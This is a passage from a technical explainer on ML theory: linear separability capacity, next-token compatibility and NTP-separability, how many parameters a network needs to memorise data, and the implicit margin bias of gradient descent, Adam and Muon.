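| 3 | 92 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 7 | 932 | 91.0% |
| 9 | 1,022 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |

The share of separable labellings for n inputs with d features equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half when n = 2d, and the change around that point gets sharper as n and d grow. With 1,000 features, all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 inputs are separable, compared with only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 inputs. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight.

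This capacity applies to a typical labelling. To guarantee that a linear classifier can fit every labelling, we need as many features as inputs, twice as many as a typical labelling needs. With nine features and ten inputs, the classifier still can't fit two of the labellings, and the data we care about could have one of them.

If the inputs are linearly independent, every labelling is separable. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the features of the n inputs. Because the rows are linearly independent, Xw = y has a solution w for any y, including the vector of ±1 labels. With that w, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, so yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 on every example, and the data are completely separated. With K classes, we solve one such system per class, so that the correct logit is 1 and the others are 0. Scaling up the weights then takes the loss towards zero.

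Conversely, if the inputs are linearly dependent, some labelling cannot be separated. There are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, for which Σ aᵢxᵢ = 0, so Σ aᵢf(xᵢ) = 0 for any weights. Suppose each input's label is the sign of its aᵢ, with either label allowed where aᵢ = 0. A separating classifier would make every term with aᵢ ≠ 0 positive, but then the sum could not be zero. For XOR, with the constant included as a feature, the aᵢ are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which are also the labels. Adding the product feature makes the four inputs linearly independent, so a linear classifier can then fit all 16 labellings.

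Cover applied the same count to curved boundaries, because a classifier that uses products of the raw measurements as features is still linear in its weights. Ten measurements and a constant make 11 features. Adding all the squares and pairwise products makes 66, which raises the capacity from 22 randomly labelled inputs to 132, provided the inputs are in general position with respect to the new features.

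### When the labels depend on the inputs

Cover's count applies to labels chosen by coin tosses. Real labels are related to the inputs, which makes them easier to separate. Candès and Sur calculated how much easier for a model in which the p features are Gaussian and the probability of y = +1 is σ(β₀ + x·β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The constant β₀ controls how unequal the classes are, and γ₀, the standard deviation of x·β, measures how strongly the label depends on the features.

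As the number of examples n and the number of features p grow in a fixed ratio, the data almost always overlap if p/n is below a threshold h, and they are almost always separable if it is above. The threshold is

h(β₀, γ₀) = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²].

Here X and Z are independent standard normal variables, Y is +1 with probability σ(β₀ + γ₀X) and −1 otherwise, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The single variable X is enough because we can rotate the features until only one carries information about the label and the other p − 1 are pure noise. The constant and the informative feature put many examples on the correct side, and the classifier can fit every label if the noise features give it enough freedom to correct the rest.

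When β₀ and γ₀ are both zero, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the features, and the formula gives h = ½, which matches Cover's result. If the labels ignore the features but 90 per cent of them are +1, the threshold falls to 0.255. Candès and Sur checked this by simulating 50 data sets of 4,000 examples for each setting. The classes overlapped in every data set when p/n was below 0.24 and were separable in every data set when it was above 0.28.

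A stronger relationship between features and labels also lowers the threshold. With balanced classes and γ₀ = 3, the best possible classifier is wrong on about 16 per cent of new examples, and evaluating the formula numerically gives a threshold of about 0.27. With 4,000 examples, a linear classifier would need about 1,100 features to fit every label, including those the best possible classifier would get wrong, compared with 2,000 features if the labels were coin tosses. The threshold goes to zero as γ₀ goes to infinity.

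*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2019) extends the result to many other two-class models and to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) replaces the limit with bounds for finite data. It shows that if the signal strength B is large, separation is very likely until the number of examples reaches the order of B times the number of features.

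These thresholds are most useful for planning before the data exist, because they depend on a signal strength that we rarely know and on features with a convenient distribution. Once we have the data, the linear programme gives a definite answer without requiring either.

### Several labels for the same input

If an input occurs with two different labels, complete separation is impossible, but the loss may still approach its lower bound. Thrampoulidis gives the exact conditions for this in a linear model that predicts the next token.

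Let hⱼ be the feature vector of distinct context j, wₖ the weight vector of token k, and pⱼ(k) the frequency of token k after context j. The logit of token k is then wₖ·hⱼ. The first condition, *compatibility*, requires a single set of weights to satisfy

(wₖ − wₗ)·hⱼ = ln(pⱼ(k)/pⱼ(l))

for every context j and every pair of tokens k and l that occur after it. These weights give the observed tokens the correct ratios. They may still give probability to tokens that never occur after the context.

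The second condition, *NTP-separability* (NTP stands for next-token prediction), handles those tokens. It requires another set of weights u for which, in every context,

(uₖ − uₗ)·hⱼ = 0 if k and l both occur, and

(uₖ − uᵥ)·hⱼ ≥ 1 if k occurs and v does not.

Adding γ times u to the weights w leaves the ratios among the observed tokens' probabilities unchanged and lowers every unobserved token's logit by at least γ relative to the observed tokens' logits. As γ grows, the unobserved tokens' probabilities and the gap both tend to zero.

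Both conditions are also necessary. If the gap tends to zero along some path of weights, the differences between observed logits must tend to the values that compatibility prescribes. A linear system that can be solved to any accuracy also has an exact solution, so compatibility holds. Subtracting that solution from the weights far along the path leaves weights that barely change the observed ratios and lower the unobserved tokens' logits without limit relative to the observed ones. A small correction to these weights gives a suitable u.

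If every context has only one continuation, there are no ratios to match and NTP-separability becomes ordinary complete separation. With several continuations, it is a form of quasi-complete separation in which the only ties are between tokens that both occur in the same context. Any other tie would leave an unobserved token with some probability.

### Two contexts and three tokens

Suppose the training text contains two contexts four times each, and the vocabulary is cat, dog and fox.

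| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "the sleepy" | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |
| After "the wild" | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The label entropies are 0.562 and 0.693 nats, so the entropy lower bound is their average, 0.628.

With two features, let "the sleepy" have the feature vector (1, 0) and "the wild" the vector (0, 1). Each token then has two weights, one for each context.

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
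| Weights w for compatibility | (ln 3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weights u for NTP-separability | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Combined weights w + γu | (ln 3 + γ, 0) | (γ, γ) | (0, γ) |

After "the sleepy", the logits for cat, dog and fox are ln 3 + γ, γ and 0. Cat is three times as likely as dog for any γ, and fox becomes less likely as γ grows. After "the wild", the logits are 0, γ and γ, so dog and fox are equally likely and cat's probability approaches 0 as γ grows. The gap to the minimum is the average of ln(1 + e^(−γ)/4) and ln(1 + e^(−γ)/2), which is 0.0025 nats at γ = 5 and 0.00002 nats at γ = 10.

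Any two linearly independent feature vectors would have worked in this example. In general, Thrampoulidis shows that both conditions hold if the number of features d exceeds the number of distinct contexts m and the m feature vectors are linearly independent. As with ordinary labels, linear independence lets us choose any logits for each context and solve linear equations for the weights that produce them. Linear independence is already possible when d equals m. Because m counts only distinct contexts, a long text made from a few contexts may need few features.

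### Too few features

With a single feature, each token has only one weight, which both contexts share. Let the feature be 1 for "the sleepy" and −1 for "the wild". Compatibility still holds, since weights of ln 3, 0 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give all the correct ratios, but NTP-separability fails. It requires equal u values for cat and dog, which both follow "the sleepy", and for dog and fox, which both follow "the wild". All three values are then equal, so u cannot rank fox below cat and dog after "the sleepy". The comparisons overlap, so the loss has a finite minimum, about 0.11 nats above the entropy lower bound, at weights of roughly 1.43, −0.48 and −0.93.

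Data can also be NTP-separable without being compatible. Suppose that cat and dog instead follow the second context equally often, that fox never does, and that the feature is 1 for the first context and 2 for the second. The u values 1, 1 and 0 then satisfy NTP-separability. But compatibility requires the weight of cat to exceed that of dog by ln 3 in the first context and by zero in the second. The best compromise is a difference of about 0.20. The weights still grow without limit, because lowering fox's weight always reduces the loss, but the gap tends to about 0.05 nats instead of zero.

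Such conflicts become likely when the equations outnumber the model's free parameters, because the equations are then compatible only for particular combinations of frequencies. With V tokens and d features, the model has V × d weights, but adding the same vector to every token's weights changes no probability, so only (V − 1)d parameters are free. A context with S different continuations imposes S − 1 equations. If every token occurs after each of the m contexts, there are m(V − 1) equations, so for most frequencies the model needs at least as many features as contexts.

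Contexts with few continuations impose fewer equations, and a context with one continuation imposes only inequalities. The model may then need far fewer features than contexts, as in the two-class case, where half as many features as inputs are enough for a typical labelling. Thrampoulidis leaves open the exact threshold for next-token prediction. For a given data set, we can still test compatibility by checking whether a system of linear equations has a solution, and test NTP-separability with a linear programme. NTP-separability alone imposes V − 1 independent constraints per context, so the test soon becomes impractical for a large vocabulary and a long text.

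All of this assumes fixed features, but a neural network learns its features along with the output weights. Both conditions apply to the features it has learned. The small transformer that Zhao and colleagues trained on stories had 128 features for about 400 distinct contexts, far short of Thrampoulidis's sufficient condition, yet it almost reached the entropy lower bound. A failed test on frozen features therefore shows only that a linear classifier can't fit every label using those features. The same network might still do so if training could change its earlier layers, provided it has enough weights.

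## Estimating how large a neural network must be

Suppose three inputs lie on a line and have the labels +1, −1 and +1 in order. A linear classifier cannot fit them because its score changes sign at most once along the line. A neural network with enough weights can fit these labels, or any other labels on distinct inputs. The number of weights it needs depends on what we know about the inputs and on how precisely the hardware stores each weight.

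### Two weights per example

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, construct a small network that fits any n distinct inputs with d measurements each, whatever their labels. It has one hidden layer of n units and computes

f(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0).

The function max(t, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. All n units share the direction a, which has d weights. Each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, so the network has 2n + d parameters.

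The construction starts by projecting each input zᵢ onto a line, which turns it into a single number xᵢ = a·zᵢ. Almost any direction a keeps all n numbers different, because two different inputs get the same number only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. We sort the inputs by xᵢ and place one threshold just below each, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Unit j then outputs zero on every input before the j-th. The equation for the first input therefore contains only w₁, and the equation for the second contains only w₁ and w₂, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time.

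With projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and targets +1, −1 and +1, the equations are

0.5w₁ = 1

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1,

which give w₁ = 2, w₂ = −8 and w₃ = 16. The correct label now has a score of 1 on every example, for a loss of 0.313 nats. Multiplying the output weights by 10 lowers the loss to 0.000045 nats, and larger factors bring it as close to zero as we like.

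The hidden units give a linear classifier n new features. The n inputs are linearly independent in these features, so the classifier can separate them under any labelling. However, some weights may be very large. If two inputs with different labels project to points 0.001 apart, f must change by 2 over that distance, so its slope there must reach at least 2,000.

The same network can handle K classes with only 2K more weights. We number the classes, solve for an f that equals the class number on every training input, and give class k the logit k·f − k²/2. When f equals the correct number y, the correct logit exceeds that of every other class k by (y − k)²/2, which is at least ½, so scaling up the logits brings the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as we like. A theorem about networks that output class numbers therefore also applies to cross-entropy.

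CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 measurements, so about 103,000 weights are enough to fit any labels. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on it had 1.2 to 1.7 million weights. They also describe a deeper version of the construction that spreads the units over k layers of about n/k units each, but its total size is still proportional to n.

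### One data set, some set, or every set

The 2n + d construction can fit every labelling of every set of n distinct inputs, which is the strongest possible guarantee. Weaker guarantees can need far fewer parameters.

| What the network must be able to fit | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| One data set with its given labels | Depends on the data, sometimes very few |
| Every labelling of some set of n inputs | At least about √n |
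| Every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs | About √n, if weights can be extremely precise |
| Every labelling of every set of n distinct inputs | Between (n − 1)/2 and 2n + d |

The lower bound in the second row comes from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a network can fit every two-class labelling. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most proportional to P², so fitting every labelling of even one well-chosen set of n inputs takes at least about √n parameters. The lower bound in the last row is a 1997 theorem by Eduardo Sontag.

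Practitioners usually face the task in the first row. A million photographs that a linear classifier can separate need only d + 1 weights. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for two classes. If inputs from different classes are always at least a fixed distance c apart, some fixed number of parameters is enough to fit a sample of any size. This is because the input space can be divided into finitely many cells, each less than c across. No cell then contains inputs from both classes, so a single network that labels the cells correctly fits every sample. The number of cells can be enormous when the inputs have many dimensions, but it does not depend on n.

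Label noise undermines this result. If an annotator sometimes labels a cat as a dog, two nearly identical photographs can have different labels, and the distance between the classes shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The network then has to store the wrong labels individually, and its size depends on n again.

### Packing many labels into one weight

Until 2021, the smallest known constructions for well-separated inputs needed about n^(2/3) parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduced this to about √n, which matches the VC lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. The network it constructs is 12 units wide but very deep, and a single weight can hold the labels of many examples.

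It also begins by projecting the inputs onto a line, scaled so that neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so their whole-number parts differ. It then divides the line into blocks and stores two long whole numbers for each block. One contains the positions of the block's points, written one after another in binary, and the other their labels.

For example, suppose a block has points at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12, with the labels cat, fox, dog and cat, and that we number cat, dog and fox 1, 2 and 3. With four binary digits per position and two per label, the stored numbers are

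positions: 0011 0110 1001 1100 = 13,980

labels: 01 11 10 01 = 121.

For an input whose projection is 9.4, the network looks up the two numbers for that input's block. It reads out positions 3 and 6, which do not match, and then 9, which does. The third label is 10 in binary, which stands for dog.

ReLU units can extract binary digits one at a time. If we write the stored number as a fraction between 0 and 1, its first digit is 1 when the fraction is at least ½. Subtracting that digit's value and doubling the remainder moves the next digit into first place, so the following layers can repeat the step. To compute each digit, the network uses an output that rises steeply from 0 to 1 just below ½, since a ReLU network cannot jump at exactly ½. The stored numbers have finitely many digits, so the rise can fit in a small interval that contains none of them.

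The square root comes from a trade-off in choosing the number of blocks. Storing the numbers takes a few weights per block. Reading them takes a number of layers proportional to the points in one block, because all the blocks share the same reading layers. Using more blocks therefore adds weights for storage but reduces the layers needed for reading. Vardi and colleagues use about √(n log n) blocks of √(n/log n) points each, or about 4,500 blocks of 220 points for a million inputs.

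The construction relies on all the inputs being well separated. Yu and colleagues adapt it to random samples from a distribution in which only inputs with different labels need to be a minimum distance apart. They also prove that for almost any such distribution, some network with about √n parameters fits the training set but generalises badly.

### Width, depth and precision

How the parameters divide between width and depth matters as well. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, study networks with width W and depth L, which have about W²L parameters. The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in a fixed number of dimensions, at least δ apart, and there are C classes. Their construction fits every such data set with

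W²L² log W ≤ constant × n(log(1/δ) + log C).

They also prove that any architecture able to fit all such data sets must satisfy

W²L² ≥ constant × n log C/(log n + log C).

If 1/δ and C grow no faster than a power of n, the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, and the product of width and depth must be about √n. For a million inputs, this product is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A deeper network can have fewer parameters.

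| Width | Depth | Parameters (W²L) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Vardi and colleagues had already found that a network of depth L needs about n/L parameters, for L up to √n.

The constants are large, however. Yang and Yang state the size of their network exactly, so we can calculate it for CIFAR-10. If the photographs are at least 0.01 apart, their settings for a narrow network give a width of 22 and a depth of 4,897, or about 2.5 million weights. This is 24 times as many as the two-layer construction needs, and the deep network becomes smaller only when there are tens of millions of inputs. It also has to store numbers 1,536 bits long, whereas ordinary hardware keeps 16 or 32 bits per weight. Theorems of this kind show how the necessary size grows, but they're a poor guide to the size of a practical network.

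The saving also depends on separation between inputs, a limited number of classes and precise weights. The network must distinguish inputs by their stored positions, and halving the separation δ adds a binary digit to each position. Jonathan Siegel showed in 2026 that if δ is exponentially small in n, the number of parameters must be proportional to n even with two classes. Yang and Yang derive the same result from their own bounds. The number of classes matters less, because a label takes only log₂ C binary digits.

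This saving is not possible for real-valued targets, which require at least n parameters however far apart the inputs are. As P parameters vary, the network's outputs on n inputs trace out a set of at most P dimensions, which cannot fill the n-dimensional space of targets if P is less than n. When n is much larger than d, the 2n + d construction uses only about twice this minimum. One-hot labels avoid the requirement because the correct logit only has to be larger than the others. The requirement does apply to distillation, where the student has to match a teacher's probabilities, which can take any value.

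If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed to fit every possible labelling must also grow in proportion to n, however deep the network is. P weights of B bits each have at most 2^(PB) settings, and n examples with two classes have 2ⁿ possible labellings, so a given architecture can fit them all only if PB is at least n. Vardi and colleagues prove a version of this bound and show that, up to logarithmic factors, n/B parameters are enough when B is at most √n. For CIFAR-10, 50,000 arbitrary ten-class labels contain about 166,000 bits, so a network with 16-bit weights needs at least about 10,400 of them.

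### Matching next-token frequencies

When a context recurs in the training data with different next tokens, a language model must match the frequencies of those tokens to reach the entropy lower bound on its loss, so its targets are real-valued. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove in *Next-token prediction capacity* that a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions in at most k/(ω − 1) contexts.

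The proof works by counting dimensions. A distribution over ω tokens has ω − 1 free numbers because its probabilities add up to 1, so the distributions for n contexts have n(ω − 1) free numbers in total. If the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its k parameters and k is less than n(ω − 1), the model cannot produce every combination of distributions, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square.

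By this count, a model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can match arbitrary next-token distributions in at most 1,000,000,000/49,999, or about 20,000, contexts. A training corpus contains billions of contexts, but this limit applies only if the model must be able to match any distributions, including those in which all 50,000 tokens follow every context. If only three tokens follow each context, there are only two ratios to match per context, so the same count gives a limit of 500 million contexts.

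In an actual corpus, every shorter beginning of a context is also a context. Madden and colleagues account for this with a bound about twice as large, or 40,000 contexts for the same model. They prove that some corpus with more contexts than this has an entropy lower bound that the model cannot approach. The model may still be able to approach the entropy lower bound of many other corpora of the same size.

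When each context has only one continuation, the precision of the weights limits how many next tokens a network can fit. Specifying one of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits. A billion 16-bit parameters hold 16 billion bits, enough for at most about a billion arbitrary next tokens.

Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer comes within a constant factor of their upper bound if most of its parameters are in its feedforward part. With m hidden units in that part, it can match any distribution in each of m contexts. The proof resembles the two-layer construction. The attention mechanism maps each context to a different number, the hidden units turn these numbers into linearly independent vectors, and solving linear equations gives the output weights. Most of the parameters are in the output layer, which has one weight for each pair of a hidden unit and a token.

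They then trained one-layer transformers on sets of 100 to 1,000 TinyStories texts, each cut to ten tokens. The sets contained between 377 and 2,637 distinct contexts. The number of parameters needed to bring the training loss within 1 per cent of the entropy lower bound grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts. This suggests that ordinary training can fit the data with close to the minimum number of parameters, at least for very small models and short texts.

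### Bits stored per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much random data larger transformers can store. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and could not be predicted from earlier ones. A sequence of 64 tokens therefore contained 704 bits. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on data sets of many sizes, and calculated the information each model stored as the total number of bits in the data minus the model's total cross-entropy in bits.

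Each model stored small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

We can use this rate to estimate the lowest training loss a model can reach. A model with a million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits. It could fit nearly all of 5,000 random sequences, which contain 3.5 million bits. With 10,000 sequences, it would be unable to store about 3.4 million bits, or 5.4 bits for each of the 640,000 tokens. Its training loss could not go much below 3.7 nats per token, however long the training continued.

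Earlier measurements were lower. *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, measured about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small two-layer transformers were trained on a table that assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in the same range. They memorised 80 per cent of their training examples, which amounts to 2.9 bits per parameter. When only the embeddings were trained and the internal layers kept their random initial weights, the rate fell to 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. For comparison, a linear classifier stores 2 bits per weight, since Cover's capacity is two random patterns per weight.

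Morris and colleagues note that their figure is a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that would store more. The figure also varied between models, from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter. If it held for image classifiers, which they did not test, fitting 50,000 random ten-class labels would need about 46,000 parameters, somewhat less than half of what the two-layer construction uses. At the same figure, a language model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could fit about 230 million arbitrary next tokens. As with linear classifiers, real labels should need fewer parameters than random ones.

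### Fits that symmetry rules out

Some network designs cannot fit certain data sets at any size, because they give the same output for different inputs. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies image classifiers whose output stays the same when a photograph is shifted sideways or up and down, where pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. If the training set contains a photograph labelled cat and a shifted copy labelled dog, no such network can fit both labels.

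The entropy lower bound calculated from the labels does not account for this conflict, because the two photographs have different pixels and each has one label. To find the lowest loss the network can approach, we have to group all shifted copies of a photograph together before counting. In a set of ten photographs with one such conflicting pair and no other copies, the pair makes up a fifth of the examples and has a label entropy of ln 2. The lowest possible loss is then 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats instead of zero, and adding parameters does not change it.

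The same applies to other built-in symmetries. A text classifier that only counts words gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same logits, so it cannot fit different labels for them. Dirksen and colleagues extend their results to reflections, rotations and any other finite group of transformations that preserve distances. The restriction is absolute only when the symmetry is exact. A network that was only trained on shifted copies may treat the copies almost alike, but it can still learn to tell two of them apart.

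Symmetry can also reduce the size of the network needed, because an invariant network that labels one photograph correctly also labels its shifted copies correctly. For two classes, Dirksen and colleagues use the geometry of the data to bound the number of parameters such a network needs. They cover each class with balls centred on some of its photographs, and each ball also covers the shifted copies of the photographs inside it. A ball can be large if it is far from the other class, but it must be small near the boundary between the classes. The bound depends on the number and shape of these balls and on the size of the photographs. The training set can grow without requiring a larger network if the new photographs fall inside the existing balls and do not change their shape.

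## Training towards the minimum and confirming that it has been reached

A model that can reach the entropy lower bound must still be trained to do so. Under cross-entropy, the loss falls steadily, but the weights keep growing and never converge. The classifier's predictions on new inputs depend on the direction in which the weights grow.

### Gradient descent on separable data

Gradient descent changes the weights at each step by a small multiple of the negative gradient of the training loss. Suppose a linear classifier with a single score f(x) already labels every example correctly. When yf(x) is large, the loss on an example is about e^(−yf(x)), and the gradient shrinks at the same rate, so training slows down as the loss falls. Halving the loss takes about as long as all the training so far and adds only about ln 2 to the lowest values of yf(x).

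Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for almost every separable data set and any small enough constant step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that makes yf(x) at least 1 on every example. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, because no other weights of the same length have a larger margin. The loss falls as 1/t, the length of the weights grows as ln t, and their direction approaches that of ŵ at a rate of 1/ln t. With K classes, the result is the same except that ŵ must make the correct logit exceed every other logit by at least 1.

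The loss has no explicit term for a large margin, so reaching one is a case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. The bias comes from the exponential in the loss. As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest yf(x) contribute almost all of the gradient, so the updates mostly raise those values. The starting point and the step size don't affect the final direction of the weights.

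### How slowly the direction settles

Two examples are enough to see the difference in speed. One has features (1, 0) and label +1, and the other has features (0, −2) and label −1. With f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two values of yf(x) are w₁ and 2w₂, so the shortest weights that make both at least 1 are (1, ½). If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the weights satisfy

w₁ + e^(w₁) = 1 + t/2 and 2w₂ + e^(2w₂) = 1 + 2t,

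where t is now the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

| t | Training loss (nats) | Length of the weights | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 4.7 | 7.8° |
| 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 | 3.6° |
| 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 15.0 | 2.4° |
| 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 20.1 | 1.8° |

The classifier predicts both labels correctly from the first step. But the second example has the larger feature, so w₂ grows faster at first, and it stays about 0.69 above half of w₁ for the rest of training. This gap matters less over time only because both weights keep growing. The angle doesn't fall below 1° until t is about 10¹⁴, when the loss is about 10⁻¹⁴ nats.

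Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the convergence rate from 1/ln t to ln t/√t for the exponential loss, which is closely related to cross-entropy.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 nats, while the error on held-out photographs fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent. The cross-entropy on the held-out photographs rose from 0.77 to 1.18 nats, even though the error rate fell. The theory for linear classifiers predicts this rise. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, growing weights make it more confident in that mistake, and the held-out loss eventually increases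 in proportion to ln t.

### Networks with several layers

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by c^L. ReLU networks whose units have no thresholds are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. To compare the margins of such networks fairly, we divide each margin by the Lth power of the weight vector's length, which gives the normalised margin.

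Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that once the total loss over all examples has dropped below ln 2, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the normalised margin. Directions that don't maximise the margin can also satisfy these conditions, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for linear classifiers. For ReLU networks, the proof also requires infinitesimally small steps.

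The length of an L-layer network's weights grows as (ln t)^(1/L), where t is training time. Between t = 10⁴ and t = 10⁸, ln t doubles, so the weights of a linear classifier roughly double in length, while those of a three-layer network grow by about 26 per cent. The loss falls as 1/(t(ln t)^(2−2/L)), slightly faster than 1/t. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits at a constant step size, its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

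### Contexts with several continuations

Thrampoulidis proves that in next-token prediction, if a linear model can reach the entropy lower bound, gradient descent with a small enough step size brings the loss to that bound. The part of the weights that sets the ratios between the probabilities of observed tokens converges, while the rest grows in the direction that separates observed from unobserved tokens by the largest margin for its length.

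For the context "the sleepy", followed by cat three times as often as by dog and never by fox, training from zero weights gives logits of about

(0.55 + γ/3, −0.55 + γ/3, −2γ/3)

for cat, dog and fox, where γ keeps growing. Many other logits would give the same probabilities, but gradient descent leaves the sum of the three logits at zero, because the three components of the gradient always cancel.

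### Adam and Muon

Most practitioners train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, so all the weights move at roughly the same speed. Suppose the only example has features (2, 1) and label +1. Gradient descent moves w₁ twice as fast as w₂, and its direction, (2, 1), gives the highest score for a given Euclidean length. Adam moves both weights about equally, and its direction, (1, 1), gives the highest score for a given *max-norm* (the size of the largest weight).

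*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the general version for two classes. Adam approaches the largest margin relative to the max-norm, and does so in polynomial time for suitable step sizes. Gradient descent with a constant step size takes exponential time to get equally close to its own maximum. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy with any number of classes and finds a rate of t^(−1/3). *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends it to networks, but shows only that the solution satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest margin, not that it reaches a true maximum. This extension assumes that the step size decays and that the direction of the weights converges.

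These results ignore the small constant ε that Adam adds to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, all the denominators are about ε, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a very large step size. In the long run it therefore favours the Euclidean margin after all.

Adam can take a very long time to reach its long-run behaviour, as *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows. If the step size decreases as 1/√t, the updates begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))², but the classifier needs a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε to get close to the largest Euclidean margin. In simulations with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83 per cent of the difference in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had begun to resemble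 gradient descent. How Adam processes the data also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam without ε favours the Euclidean margin if it processes one example at a time.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. In its ideal form, it sets all the nonzero singular values of the update matrix to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction it acts on. Fan and colleagues show that this update, without momentum, favours the largest margin relative to the weight matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value).

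Computing singular values exactly is slow, so the usual implementation approximates the result with five rounds of a polynomial formula, after dividing the matrix by its norm plus a small constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, on separable data with a linear classifier, this version favours the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. This again happens because the constant dominates once the gradients are small. Removing the constant doesn't necessarily restore the behaviour of the exact computation. In one example, maximising the spectral margin requires the ratio of two weights to be 1 and maximising the Euclidean margin requires it to be 2, but five rounds without the constant give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4.

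The limiting direction of Adam or Muon is therefore a poor guide to a run of ordinary length, because the constants dominate only when the gradients are tiny. Whether any of these margins explains good performance on new data is a separate question.

### When small batches converge fast

Sampling noise normally forces stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to reduce its step size over time, which makes it slow. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, prove that this is unnecessary if one finite set of weights w* brings the loss on every example to zero. They assume that the loss on each example is convex with curvature at most β, and that the average loss has curvature of at most λ and at least α > 0 in every direction. The lower limit is called *strong convexity*. With batches of m examples and a constant step size of η = m/(β + λ(m − 1)), the expected loss after t steps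 is at most

(λ/2)(1 − ηα)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖²,

where w₀ is the starting point. The bound shrinks by the same factor at every step because SGD has no noise at w*.

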